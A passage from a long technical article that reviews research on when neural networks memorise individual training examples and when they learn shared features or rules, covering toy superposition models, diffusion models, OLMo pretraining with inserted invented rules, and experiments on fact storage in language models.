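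T = 10 / (1 − 0.999) = 10,000

At a sparsity of 0.99, it means only 1,000, which fits the tenfold shift that Hobbhahn saw.

The table below compares this figure with the dataset sizes at which the original networks and the replication changed. The second and third columns follow from the sparsity.

| Examples, T | Average occurrences of each feature | Other examples that share a feature with a given example | What happens at this size |
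|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | about 1 | Regular polygons start to break up in the replication |
| 700 | 0.7 | about 7 | Regular polygons start to break up in the original |
| 5,000 | 5 | about 50 | Features take over in the original |
| 10,000 | 10 | about 100 | Jermyn's rule of thumb predicts the switch |
| 20,000 | 20 | about 200 | Features take over in the replication |

The original and the replication differ by a factor of four, even though Jermyn followed the published procedure as closely as he could. The estimate of ten could therefore be off by a factor of two in either direction. He also found that the curves lined up less neatly in networks with more dimensions, and that the dimensionality of the stored features fell as the dataset grew beyond the switch, which he could not explain.

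The result supports the idea that a network needs a minimum amount of evidence before it can store a shared feature. But the "ten occurrences" also provide variety. Because the examples are random, the feature appears with about nine others each time, almost always a different nine. If the same ten features had always appeared together in the same proportions, the network could not have separated them, however often they occurred.

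The experiment also gave every feature in a network the same frequency. It therefore shows when a whole network switches from storing examples to storing features, but the hypothesis is about rare and frequent patterns in the same network. Jermyn's next experiment comes closer to testing that, because a few examples appear more often than the rest.

### When a repeated example displaces a feature

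Jermyn repeated individual examples in training sets large enough for the network to learn features. Two or three copies of an example changed little, but with more copies the network stored the repeated example alongside its features. In one case, with 30,000 training examples and one of them appearing five times, the network learned four features and stored the repeated example in place of the fifth feature it would normally have learned.

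Each additional repeated example displaced another feature. When more than five examples were repeated, the network stored five of them and no features. Example-specific and shared directions can therefore coexist in superposition, but they compete for the same space.

Jermyn roughly estimates how many copies this takes by weighing benefits against drawbacks. Let N be the number of features, R the number of copies of the repeated example and A the typical strength of an active feature.

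1. A feature occurs T(1 − S) times in the training set, so storing it is worth about A × T(1 − S).
2. An example contains N(1 − S) active features. Storing it recovers all of them, on each of its R occurrences, so this is worth about R × N(1 − S) × A.
3. Storing the example is worth more when R > T/N. The sparsity cancels out.

The argument ignores constant factors, so the prediction is only that the threshold should be proportional to T/N. Jermyn tested this with a single repeated example in two set-ups, one with 10,000 features at a sparsity of 0.999 and the other with 1,000 features at 0.99. He counted the example as memorised if its dimensionality was among the top 0.1% in the training set. At larger values of T/N, the boundary between memorised and not memorised followed the line

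R = 0.4 T/N

At low values of T/N, networks needed more copies than the line predicts, and more even than T/N itself. For example, with 30,000 examples and 10,000 features, T/N is 3 and the line puts the threshold just above one copy, but two or three copies had little effect. The data were also noisy, perhaps because networks with only two dimensions are hard to train. Some networks near the boundary stored the repeated example partway through training but lost it by the end.

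The evidence that sparsity doesn't matter is weaker than the evidence for the line. In both set-ups an average example has ten active features, so T/N is always a tenth of the number of times each feature occurs. A threshold of 4% of the feature's count would fit the same data equally well. Telling the two thresholds apart would require varying the number of active features per example.

Under either reading, a raw count is a poor guide to what the network stores. With 1,000 features at a sparsity of 0.99 and 100,000 examples, the line predicts that about 40 copies of an example are enough to displace a feature that occurs about 1,000 times. The example needs far fewer occurrences because storing it recovers ten active features at once, whereas storing the feature recovers one.

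In this experiment, repeating an example makes the network more likely to store that example individually and leaves less room for shared features. The network is more likely to learn a shared feature when that feature occurs more often across varied examples. For a language model, the equivalent of the repeated example could be a much-copied licence text, and later experiments directly varied repetition in language-model training.

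### Searching for memorised images

The toy networks are easy to inspect because the experimenters know the true features. In most networks the true features are unknown, but the training examples are known, so researchers can still check whether the network has memorised them. Chris Olah, a co-author of the original paper, did this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. The network had one hidden layer of 512 neurons.

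A memorised image will probably also activate some shared features, which the original measure of dimensionality does not allow for. Olah therefore used maximal data dimensionality, which searches for the direction v that best isolates an example from the rest:

Dᵢ* = maximum over v of (v·hᵢ)² / Σⱼ(v·hⱼ)²

The measure equals 1 for a training example if some direction responds to that example and no other. Most images had similar values, but a few scored almost 100 times as high as a typical image, and these tended to be odd-looking digits. Olah was tempted to believe that the network had memorised them as special cases, but called the evidence far from conclusive.

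A ratio of 100 is about as large as it could be. According to Hobbhahn, the values add up to the number of neurons that are ever active. With 512 neurons and the 60,000 images of the full MNIST training set, the average value is below 0.01, so an image with 100 times the average has a direction almost to itself.

Hobbhahn reproduced the pattern on 50,000 images. In the toy network, the measure also tracked the change from memorising examples to storing features. But several of his other findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that it detects memorisation:

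- The curve of values, sorted from highest to lowest, barely changed between the randomly initialised network and the trained one. The ranking of the images also stayed much the same.
- Training images that the network misclassified were spread across the whole range. He had expected them to have low values, because the network had not learned them.
- Weight decay had almost no effect, although he had expected it to make the network rely more on shared features.

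The first finding is the most damaging, because a network with random weights has not memorised anything. One possible explanation is that the measure is mathematically the same as leverage, which statisticians use to find data points far from the others. An odd-looking image is likely to produce unusual activations even in an untrained network. In Hobbhahn's first version, which did not scale the images to the same length, digits with thick strokes were identified as exceptions. A high value may therefore show only that an image is unusual, not that the network stored it.

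### How far these networks are from language models

Unlike the patterns in a language model's training data, the toy features are independent, equally important and equally frequent, so there is no long tail in which some features could be memorised while others are shared. The ten-occurrence figure therefore shouldn't be read as the number of times a language model must see a fact or a word.

The toy networks also trained on all their data 50,000 times, whereas a language model typically sees most of its text once or a few times. The task differs too. The toy network reconstructs an entire example from two numbers, while a language model reciting a passage has to recognise the preceding words and supply the next one at every step. The toy experiment does not show that language models have a direction for "this exact passage", which would be a natural counterpart to a data-point feature.

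Henighan and colleagues carefully tuned the training procedure to obtain clean polygons. They also chose data that favoured this result, with features so sparse that two examples seldom share one. English sentences, however, nearly always have words, grammar and topics in common, so a network that stores one sentence can reuse much of what it has learned from the others.

### Tests in larger networks

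The closest test of the account in larger networks comes from diffusion models, which generate images by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed a small denoising autoencoder, a network that recovers a clean image from a noisy copy. They proved that if there are at least as many neurons as training images, training has a locally optimal solution that stores each image in the weights of its own neuron. If there are far more images than neurons, and the images fall into well-sampled clusters, there is a solution that stores the main directions of variation within each cluster. The proof assumes that the clusters point away from one another, and it does not guarantee that training will reach either solution.

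In practice, training produced both kinds of weights. A network trained on 5 photographs of faces had recognisable copies of them in its weights, while one trained on 10,000 had learned general patterns of variation. Zhang and colleagues also proved a version of the result for mixed data, in which the network memorises duplicated images and generalises from clusters of distinct ones. A network they trained on such data had both kinds of weights, which matches Jermyn's result with repeated examples.

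The same signs appeared in full-sized image generators, including Stable Diffusion v1.4. Memorised images produced spiky activations, concentrated in a few neurons, while other images produced more evenly spread activity. A detector based on this difference found 96% of the memorised images from Stable Diffusion and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. Spiky activations alone do not prove that a neuron is used for only one image, but the way the output responds to small changes in the input gives more direct evidence. Near a memorised image, the response was largely confined to a few directions, and the direction of the stored image dominated.

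These results support the distinction between storing examples and storing features, but not the idea that memorised examples overlap. In the solution that Zhang and colleagues derive, each memorised image has its own neuron. Their network had enough dimensions to keep the examples apart, whereas the toy network had only two. Overlap among memorised examples may therefore result from having too few dimensions rather than from memorisation itself.

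For language models, the nearest evidence is about how much information they store rather than how they arrange it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) first trained small GPT-style models on random strings, which contain no regularities to learn. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter, however many strings they were trained on. The researchers then trained models on short, deduplicated passages of web text. Test loss rose as the dataset's size in bits approached the model's capacity, and fell once the dataset exceeded it. They suggest that a model that can no longer store passages individually has to share information between them.

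This resembles the toy network's double descent, but the proposed cause is different. Jermyn's result ties the switch to how often features recur, while Morris and colleagues tie it to the model running out of room. A larger dataset both repeats features more often and takes up more of the model's room, so varying the dataset alone cannot separate the two explanations. Varying the model's size can, and the evidence from doing so favours a role for capacity. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* reports that larger diffusion models need more training images before they stop memorising and start to generalise, which would follow from the 2026 study's explanation if larger models have more room for individual images. Between these two stages, it finds "spurious patterns", which it counts separately from memorised and generalised images. *Memorization to Generalization* (2025)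 also finds a gradual change, with memorisation starting to fall at one dataset size and levelling off at a larger one.

But spare capacity does not always lead to memorisation. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on modular division, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. They trained each model on half of the possible problems and tested it on the rest. Some models had more than enough capacity to memorise their half but generalised straight away.

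Song and Ye explain this by comparing two speeds. They measured how long each model took to learn division well enough to solve unseen problems, and how long it took to memorise an equally large set of random answers. Memorisation took longer when the data would fill more of the model's capacity. Their fitted formula gives about 37 passes through the data for a set that would fill a tenth of the capacity, and about 3,100 for one that would fill half. Larger models therefore memorised much faster. Grokking, in which a model fits its training data first and generalises only later, began near the point where memorisation became faster than generalisation, though with a consistent offset.

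The length of training also matters in diffusion models. According to *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026), memorisation begins later in proportion to the size of the dataset, and earlier in larger models. With very large datasets, it would begin only after more training than is realistic. Whether a network stores an example or a feature can therefore depend on when training stops, even with the same data, frequencies and network.

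## Pretraining experiments that insert a rule at a chosen frequency

Every feature in a given toy network had the same frequency, so those experiments could not show what happens to a rare pattern when common ones compete with it. Researchers can test this by inventing a rule that ordinary text does not contain, mixing examples of it into a language model's training text at a chosen rate, and testing the model on new examples. Researchers at Anthropic, Stanford and other institutions did this in 2026 with models of five sizes. According to The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills*, they found that small models sometimes fail to learn rare tasks reliably even in extremely long training runs.

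They began with a network simple enough to analyse exactly. They used it to predict which patterns a network of a given size keeps and how training on common tasks erases the others.

### Frequency times importance

The simple network compresses 1,024 input numbers into N numbers, where N is its width, and uses them to predict the answers to several tasks. Each task has its own output, and a label tells the network which task an example belongs to. A task's answer depends on several features of the input, some more than others. The utility of a feature is

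uₖⱼ = πₖ × λₖⱼ

where πₖ is the fraction of training examples that come from task k, and λₖⱼ is the importance of feature j within that task. Frequency here means a task's share of the data mixture.

The researchers proved that the network with the lowest possible loss keeps the N features with the largest utilities and drops the rest. The proof assumes that the network is linear and that all the features point in perpendicular directions. Under these assumptions, dropping a feature adds exactly its utility to the loss, whatever else the network keeps.

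For example, suppose 96% of examples come from a common task and 4% from a rare one. Each task depends on five features, with importances of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25.

| Importance within the task | Utility in the common task | Rank | Utility in the rare task | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.04 | 5 |
| 1/4 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.01 | 7 |
| 1/9 | 0.107 | 3 | 0.0044 | 8 |
| 1/16 | 0.06 | 4 | 0.0025 | 9 |
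| 1/25 | 0.0384 | 6 | 0.0016 | 10 |

A network of width 4 learns four features of the common task and none of the rare one. Replacing the common task's fourth feature with the rare task's main feature would reduce the rare task's contribution to the loss by 0.04 but increase the common task's by 0.06. More training does not help, because the network already has the lowest loss possible at that width. A network of width 5 does learn the rare task's main feature.

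At width 4, the rare task would have to make up more than 1/17 of the examples, about 5.9%, for the network to learn any of it. If the importances continued in the same pattern, the threshold at width 10 would be only about 1%. In this model, the frequency required to learn a task therefore depends on the network's size and the other tasks in the data.

The researchers tested the ranking on 32 tasks, with the most common making up about 62% of the examples and the rarest about 0.06%. When each task had a single feature, the theory predicted that a network would need a width of k to learn the k-th most common task, and the results matched as closely as the gaps between the tested widths allowed. Even in runs ten times longer than usual, the loss on tasks that did not fit stayed close to that of a network that always guesses the average answer. When the researchers also varied how many features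 each task needed, utility still predicted the order in which the network learned the tasks, but frequency alone no longer did.

This budget is similar to the one Scherlis and colleagues analysed, but patterns can't share a dimension because the network is linear. The network also received new random examples at every step, so it had no fixed set to memorise. The theorem therefore concerns whether a network learns a rare pattern at all. It doesn't predict that rare patterns overlap or that a network stores them one by one.

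### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

The ranking describes the expected result of training. A network of width 1, trained on two tasks with one feature each, illustrates how training reaches that result. The network can represent only one direction, which lies at an angle θ to the common task's feature. When θ is 0°, the network represents only the common task, and when θ is 90°, it represents only the rare one.

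1. A batch of rare examples turns the direction slightly towards the rare task's feature.
2. The next batch, made up of common examples, turns it part of the way back.
3. After G common batches in a row, a small angle θ₀ has shrunk to about (1 − 2η)ᴳ θ₀, where η is the learning rate.
4. If G is large, little of the first step survives when the next rare batch arrives, and the network has to start again.

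With a learning rate of 0.01, about 82% of the angle is left after 10 common batches and about 13% after 100.

A wider network can represent the common tasks and still have directions to spare. Once it has learned the common tasks well, they produce only small updates. The researchers proved that the size of the common tasks' gradient, which determines how far a batch moves the weights, is at most

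2√(λδ)

where δ is the loss that remains on the common tasks and λ is the largest utility among their features. Reducing the remaining loss a hundredfold therefore reduces the maximum pull tenfold. What the network learned from a rare batch can then last until the next one and add to it. The researchers describe this as reduced interference, but they mean conflict between training updates, not the misreading of features whose directions overlap.

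To isolate the effect of forgetting, they kept the rare task's total frequency fixed and changed only the gap between batches that contained it. They left the task out for G steps, then added enough examples to one batch to make up for the absence. With a batch size of 512, the schedules ranged from about 20 rare examples every 64 steps to about 400 every 1,280 steps. The utility ranking is the same in both cases, so any difference must come from the course of training.

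Networks of every width retained less of the rare task when the gaps between its batches were longer, and retention fell much more steeply in narrow networks. After each rare batch, a narrow network represented the task briefly and then lost almost all of it, while a wide one kept enough for later batches to build on. The common tasks were largely unaffected. Two patterns that appear the same number of times can therefore have different outcomes in the same network if one arrives in bursts and the other steadily, which is further evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis.

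### Two invented rules in ordinary text

The researchers trained versions of OLMo, a family of language models with openly available training data, in five sizes from 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They used up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, in about 50,000 batches, and inserted examples of one of two invented rules.

Both rules use 100 tokens chosen at random from the vocabulary, each with a secret value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, each example is two of these tokens followed by a label showing whether the first has the lower value. In "address analyze pony", for instance, "pony" means yes. In the modular addition task, the third token's value is the sum of the first two, wrapping round to 0 at 100. Each rule has 10,000 possible examples. The researchers used half for training and the other half for testing, so a model that had only stored the training examples would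 have to guess on the test.

The frequencies ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ down to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, or from roughly 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. At the lowest frequency, a run of 50,000 batches contains about 5,000 examples, which is also the number of distinct training pairs, so each pair appears about once. At one example per batch, each pair appears about ten times. Raising the frequency adds repeats of the same pairs and hardly any new ones. This is close to the test needed for the weak form of the hypothesis, which changes only the count.

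Larger models learned the rules at lower frequencies than smaller models did. The Decoder describes heatmaps of training loss and test accuracy in which successes appear almost exclusively among the larger models at the higher frequencies. The larger models also succeeded on unseen pairs, so they had done more than fit the training examples. On modular addition, only larger models trained at higher frequencies showed grokking.

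At 10 to 100 comparison examples per batch, models of different sizes that predicted ordinary text equally well had about the same loss on the inserted task. At one example per batch, the smaller models departed from this pattern one after another, as their task loss levelled off while that of the larger models kept falling. Larger models also reached a lower task loss for the same amount of computation, so their advantage at this frequency was not just due to using more computation.

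The spacing of examples mattered here as well. The researchers inserted either one comparison example in every batch or the same total in bursts, the largest being 100 examples every 100 batches. The widest gaps raised the task loss, while short gaps made almost no difference.

These results contradict the strong form of the hypothesis, because one model abstracted a rule that another did not, even though both saw it at the same frequency. They support the weak form, because models were more likely to learn a shared rule when it had a higher count, and larger models needed a lower count. But at low frequencies, models that did not abstract the rule usually learned poorly, rather than storing examples one by one as the hypothesis predicts. If they had memorised the rare examples, their training loss on those examples would have been low.

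The results also complicate the description-length account. Writing down the order of 100 tokens takes about 525 bits, while a list of 5,000 yes-or-no answers takes 5,000, so the comparison rule is about ten times shorter than the list at every frequency and model size. Small models still failed to learn the rule when it was rare. This is consistent with the account, because storing nothing about a rare pattern can take the fewest bits overall.

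That account has more trouble explaining modular addition. A list of 5,000 answers takes about 33,000 bits, so a rule saves far more, yet this task appears to need many more examples. To compare the task's features across model sizes, the experiments used a frequency of 7.8 × 10⁻³ for addition, more than 3,000 times the 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ used for comparison. Even a short rule can be hard for gradient descent to find.

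The theory also suggested that larger networks would have less need for rules, but in these runs only the larger models learned the rare rules. Ordinary text made up nearly all of the training data and may have left small models too little capacity for either a list or a rule.

### The rule inside the models

A model can solve the comparison task for unseen pairs by ordering all 100 tokens along a single direction and checking which of the two comes first. The researchers looked for such a direction in a model that had clearly learned the task. They used distributed alignment search, a method trained to find a part of the activations that controls a chosen variable, here the value of one of the two tokens.

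They then took the activations for one example, replaced the part along this direction with the same part from another example, and checked whether the answer changed as it would if the token itself had changed. With a single direction in the model's first layer, it did so 96% of the time. The model therefore used the order when it answered, and this test is much stronger evidence of that than a correlation between activations and token values would be.

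This direction is a shared feature by the definitions used so far, because the model reuses it for thousands of pairs, including pairs absent from the training data. But each token has its own position along the direction, which a model can learn only from examples that contain that token, and each token appears in about 100 of the training pairs. The abstraction therefore consists of a shared scale and 100 separately learned positions, so "memorised" and "abstracted" can describe different parts of how a model performs a single task.

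For modular addition, the researchers looked for Fourier modes, which are regular waves in the activations as the answer runs from 0 to 99. Networks that have grokked modular addition are known to use such waves, because the waves repeat in the same way as the sums. The researchers counted a wave if it accounted for more than twice the variation it would if all waves were equally strong, and added up the counts across layers.

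Across all model sizes and several frequencies, models with more of the token-order and wave features did better on unseen examples. Larger size and higher frequency each made these features appear sooner. The direct intervention tested only the comparison direction in a successful model. For the other models, the evidence is how well a linear fit could recover the token order from the activations, which does not show that a model with a partial order used it.

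### Measuring the conflict between updates

The researchers also checked whether ordinary text disrupted the comparison task in the way results from the simple network suggested. They inserted 100 examples every 100 batches and examined the neurons in the first layer that received the largest updates from the task. At each step, they used all 10,000 examples to calculate the direction in which the weights should move to improve performance on the task. They compared this direction with the update from the actual batch using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions match and 0 if they are perpendicular.

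In batches with inserted examples, the similarity averaged 0.08 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 in the 300-million-parameter model. Between insertions, it usually fell back towards zero. In the 20-million-parameter model, it fluctuated widely even when the batch contained the task.

The difference comes from the part of the update produced by ordinary text. In the smallest of these three models, the similarity between that part and the task direction was 0.10, with a spread of 0.09. In the largest, it was 0.00008, with a spread of 0.02, so the two were almost perpendicular. The researchers attribute the small model's figure to chance collisions. Unrelated directions are less likely to align in more dimensions, which explains part of the contrast and is also a plausible reason why width helps.

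A positive similarity means that ordinary text was moving the weights towards the task at that step. The small model's figure is therefore evidence of noise on the relevant neurons, but not of a steady pull away from the rule. The loss between insertions is better evidence of forgetting, and it shows that larger models kept more of the improvement from each set of 100 examples.

The researchers regard their explanation of why size helps as complementary to two others, that a larger model can express more complicated functions and that it learns more from each example. They did not test models above 4 billion parameters or models trained for much longer than usual. They chose frequencies similar to those of tasks that OLMo learns from ordinary text, so much rarer or much more common rules might behave differently. In the language-model runs they varied frequency but not complexity, because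 they had no good measure of complexity for natural tasks.

### Retaining examples on the way to a rule

The researchers also proposed that memorisation can help a model learn an abstraction, based on the same experiments. A few examples are too little evidence for a general rule, so what the model keeps from them must be at least partly specific to those examples. If it keeps enough of this information until more examples arrive, it can combine them into the rule. The researchers see this as consistent with Feldman's case for memorising rare examples. In his theory, however, a stored example helps with later examples like it, whereas here it helps the model find something more general.

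There is fairly good evidence for the first half of this proposal, that retention helps. Widening the gaps between examples made learning worse even though the total number of examples stayed the same. It is less clear that the models retained individual examples. In the simple network, a partial turn towards the task's own feature survives between rare batches. Because this incomplete feature already serves every example of the task, it is not item-specific storage.

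Grokking on modular addition is closer to what the proposal describes, because those models fitted their training pairs before they could solve new ones. The rule might still have developed separately from the stored pairs. Song and Ye's transformers sometimes generalised on modular division straight away, so a model does not always need to fit its training examples first. To show that stored pairs help the rule develop, an experiment would have to remove them partway through training and check whether the rule then took longer to appear.

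### Thresholds for other rules and for facts

Two other groups have found that a model can fail to learn a rule at all when examples are too rare. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained models with 163 million parameters on ordinary text mixed with sentences stating which of two countries is larger. These sentences made up 0%, 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% of the data. At 0% and 0.01%, the models never learned to compare areas. At 0.1%, the ability began to appear after about 2,500 training steps, and at 1% within the first 1,000.

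Early in training, the models that failed to learn the comparison favoured whichever country the text had mentioned more often. Later, they favoured the country in a particular position in the question. A model may therefore fail to learn a rare rule because it learns an easier shortcut from the rest of the text. Even the models that learned the comparison were still more accurate when the right answer was the more frequently mentioned country.

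To test for memorised answers, Chan and colleagues trained another model with a 1% share but left out a fifth of the country pairs. The countries' areas came to predict the model's answers about as well for these pairs as for pairs in the training data. They ran this check only at the highest share, so it doesn't show whether models near the threshold had learned the rule or memorised answers. Raising the share also added new pairs. If a sentence takes about 20 tokens, the 0.01% mixture had room for only about 5,000 sentences, too few to cover the 23,220 possible pairs.

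In another experiment, the researchers kept the share at 0.1% but chose text in which all countries appeared about equally often, instead of a few dominating. The models then learned the comparison sooner and relied on it more. Having many rarely mentioned countries had apparently slowed the models in learning a rule that applied to all of them, although the researchers acknowledge that choosing different text also changed its topics.

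On the same question, OLMo-2 models trained without any inserted sentences differ by size. The versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare areas, even after about 4 trillion tokens. The 13-billion version began to do so at about 1 trillion tokens and the 32-billion version at about 400 billion. These are observations of existing models, so they can't establish how often the training text has to contain relevant examples.

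Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, inserted worked examples of finding the slope of a line through two points into the training data, with new random coordinates each time. Memorising answers is practically useless for this task because there are 99 million possible problems. The researchers tested each model on 1,000 random problems. Accuracy stayed low until the model size or the proportion of mathematical text passed a threshold, and then rose sharply.

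Gu and colleagues found the same kind of threshold with biographies of invented people, whose birthplaces and employers were random. No rule can predict these facts, so a model has to store them individually. They explain the thresholds by limited capacity, with a model using each additional bit wherever it reduces the loss most. This resembles the utility ranking but applies to stored facts. Their explanation predicts that the minimum frequency for learning a fact falls as a power of model size, with an exponent of about 1.28. In their experiments the exponent was 1.15, so a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

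Arbitrary facts and general rules both have a threshold, so passing it does not determine whether a model memorises or abstracts. Frequency and model size together appear to determine whether the model learns the pattern, and whether it memorises the pattern or learns a rule depends partly on whether any rule covers the instances. Raising the frequency added new examples in the slope experiment, but mostly repeated the same 5,000 in the OLMo comparison runs. Models learned a rule in both cases, so the extra occurrences don't all have to be new once the examples are varied enough to reveal the rule.

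## Controlled experiments that separate repetition from variety

The training pairs in the OLMo runs were already varied, so those runs do not show how repetition affects a pattern with few distinct instances. Testing that requires controlling the number of copies and the number of distinct versions separately. Experimenters have done this with invented facts that no rule can predict and invented tasks that a general method can solve.

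### Reciting a fact and answering a question about it

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. In the simplest dataset, each person has one biography of six sentences, always in the same order. They trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on these biographies, with about 540 passes through the data. They then trained it further on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half.

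The model could recite the biographies, predicting the first token of each fact correctly more than 99% of the time. But it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, the only fact that always came straight after the person's name. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes, also failed.

Accuracy changed a great deal when the researchers varied the biographies:

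| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, all in the same order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

The training settings were the same in every row, so each fact had about the same number of exposures. In the bottom row, the model read each version about a fifth as often as it read the single biography in the top row. The strong form of the hypothesis cannot explain why accuracy rose tenfold when variety increased, repetition fell and the number of exposures stayed about the same. Reordering the sentences also helped more than rewording them, so the main obstacle was apparently the fixed order of the facts rather than a lack of synonyms.

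### What the model uses to look up a fact

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each fact from the model's last layer. They left the model unchanged apart from a small adjustment to its input embeddings, and tested the classifiers just before each of the six facts in each biography.

With one biography per person, a classifier predicted the employer with at most 2.4% accuracy at any of the earlier points, compared with 1.5% for always guessing the most common employer. Just before the employer's name, accuracy jumped to 99.5%. The model had apparently linked the employer to the particular run of sentences that preceded it, so the person's name alone was not enough for it to answer a question. With five reworded and shuffled biographies, accuracy was close to 100% at the first point, before any of the facts had appeared. The accuracy of a second set of classifiers,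 which used only the name, closely matched each model's accuracy in answering questions.

These classifiers show when a fact becomes readable in the activations, but not which weights hold it. Still, both models must store Anya Forger's employer as a separate fact, because it doesn't help predict anyone else's. Variety let the model retrieve this fact from her name alone instead of from a whole passage. The model must use the same method to look up many people's employers by name, because training on questions about half of the people was enough for it to answer questions about the other half.

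### Variety from other people's biographies

A model can learn to retrieve a fact it has seen in only one wording if it has seen similar facts in several wordings. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 people, each with five reworded and shuffled biographies, and then trained the model on questions about this group only. Its accuracy on the first group, who had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them had not changed. When the language model Llama wrote the biographies in a more natural style, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Replacing the second group with general English text did not have this effect, so the benefit came from varied text about similar facts.

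Questions can have the same effect if they are part of the original training data. A model trained on one biography per person and questions about half of the people correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. However, questions made up 80% of the entries in that run, far more than in ordinary training text.

Both results suggest that a model can store an obscure person's details in a usable form because it was trained on varied text about better-known people. How it stores a fact doesn't depend only on how often, or in how many ways, the training data states that fact. But these models were trained on every biography many times, so the experiments do not show that the same would happen with a fact that appears only once or twice.

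### Bits per parameter at 100 and 1,000 exposures

Accuracy on questions shows whether a model can use a fact, but not how much information it has stored. A later part of the *Physics of Language Models* series (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured storage in models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, trained on facts about up to 10 million invented people.

Each person's details are one of S₀ equally likely combinations, which amounts to log₂ S₀, or about 47.6 bits. A model that has learned nothing has to guess among all of them, while a perfect model has a loss of zero. The loss therefore shows how many of the 47.6 bits the model has stored. With a similar term for names, the number of bits stored per parameter is

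R = N × [log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

Here N is the number of people, N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), P is the number of parameters, and p₁ and p₂ are the model's losses on names and details.

After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, almost regardless of their depth and width. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1. At these rates, a model with 100 million parameters could hold the details of about 3.8 million people after 1,000 exposures, and about half as many after 100. On average, each of the first 100 exposures added about 0.01 bits per parameter, compared with about 0.001 for each of the next 900.

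Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a model stores 1 bit per parameter when it learns rare facts, meaning those with 100 exposures each. Every fact in a given run had the same number of exposures, so this figure applies to a model trained only on moderately rare facts. A model may store a rare fact less well when that fact competes with common ones.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites these results alongside the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues found, and concludes that capacity is between 2 and 4 bits per parameter. It also cites an estimate that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

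Variety had little effect on the amount stored. Models trained on one fixed biography per person, repeated 1,000 times, stored only slightly less than 2 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the small shortfall to capacity used to memorise the sentences themselves. In the question experiments, however, facts learned from one fixed biography were almost impossible to retrieve by name. Two models can therefore store nearly the same number of bits about the same people even when only one can answer questions about them.

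Other results hint at how tightly the models pack facts. Rounding each 16-bit weight to 8 bits after training barely affected capacity, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to about 0.7 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li also mention, without publishing the data, that removing the last layer of a nearly full model could destroy far more than that layer's share of the facts. This suggests that each fact is stored across several layers, where different facts presumably share weights. It fits the idea that memorised items overlap, although shared weights are not the same as overlapping directions in the activations.

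### The effect of the surrounding text

"Frequency" can also mean mixture share, and the same paper includes an experiment that holds this share fixed. One eighth of the tokens came from biographies that the researchers wanted the model to learn. The other seven eighths came from "junk" biographies of either 100 million other people or only 1,000.

| Junk biographies | Exposures of each useful fact | Capacity for useful facts, compared with 100 exposures and no junk |
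|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | 100 | 20 times lower |
| 100 million people | 300 | 3 times lower |
| 100 million people | 600 | 1.5 times lower |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | 1.3 times lower |
| 1,000 people | 100 | Unchanged |
| 100 million people, with a marker before each useful biography | 100 | 2 times lower |
| 100 million people, with a marker before each useful biography | 300 | Unchanged |

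At 100 exposures, models' capacity to store the useful facts differed by a factor of 20 depending on the junk data around them, even though the facts' count and share of the mixture stayed the same. Count and share alone therefore do not determine how much a model stores about a fact.

The theory from the OLMo study offers a plausible explanation. A model quickly learns about 1,000 people whose biographies are repeated many times, and text it already predicts well produces only small updates. It learns almost nothing about 100 million people who each appear too rarely, so their biographies keep producing large updates that disturb what it has learned from the useful biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li did not measure the updates, so this remains a conjecture.

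The long tail of web text resembles the harmful kind of junk, so the minimum mixture share that Gu and colleagues found for learning biographies should depend on what else is in the mixture. The marker, a special token comparable to a website's name at the top of a page, reduced the damage without adding exposures.

### From a stored list of tasks to a general method

Researchers cannot use arbitrary facts to study when variety makes a model learn a rule instead of storing individual items, but they can use in-context learning. In-context learning is a model's ability to work out a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights.

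Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression. Each task is a list w of eight random numbers. The model receives up to 16 examples, each with a random input x and the output w·x plus noise, and predicts each output from the examples before it. Training uses a fixed set of M tasks, with new inputs and noise in every sequence.

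Two methods can solve this problem, and both have exact formulas. A model can store all M tasks and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples so far:

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. This achieves the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, but it can only ever produce mixtures of tasks on the list. Alternatively, the model can use ridge regression, which treats w as unknown and estimates it from the examples:

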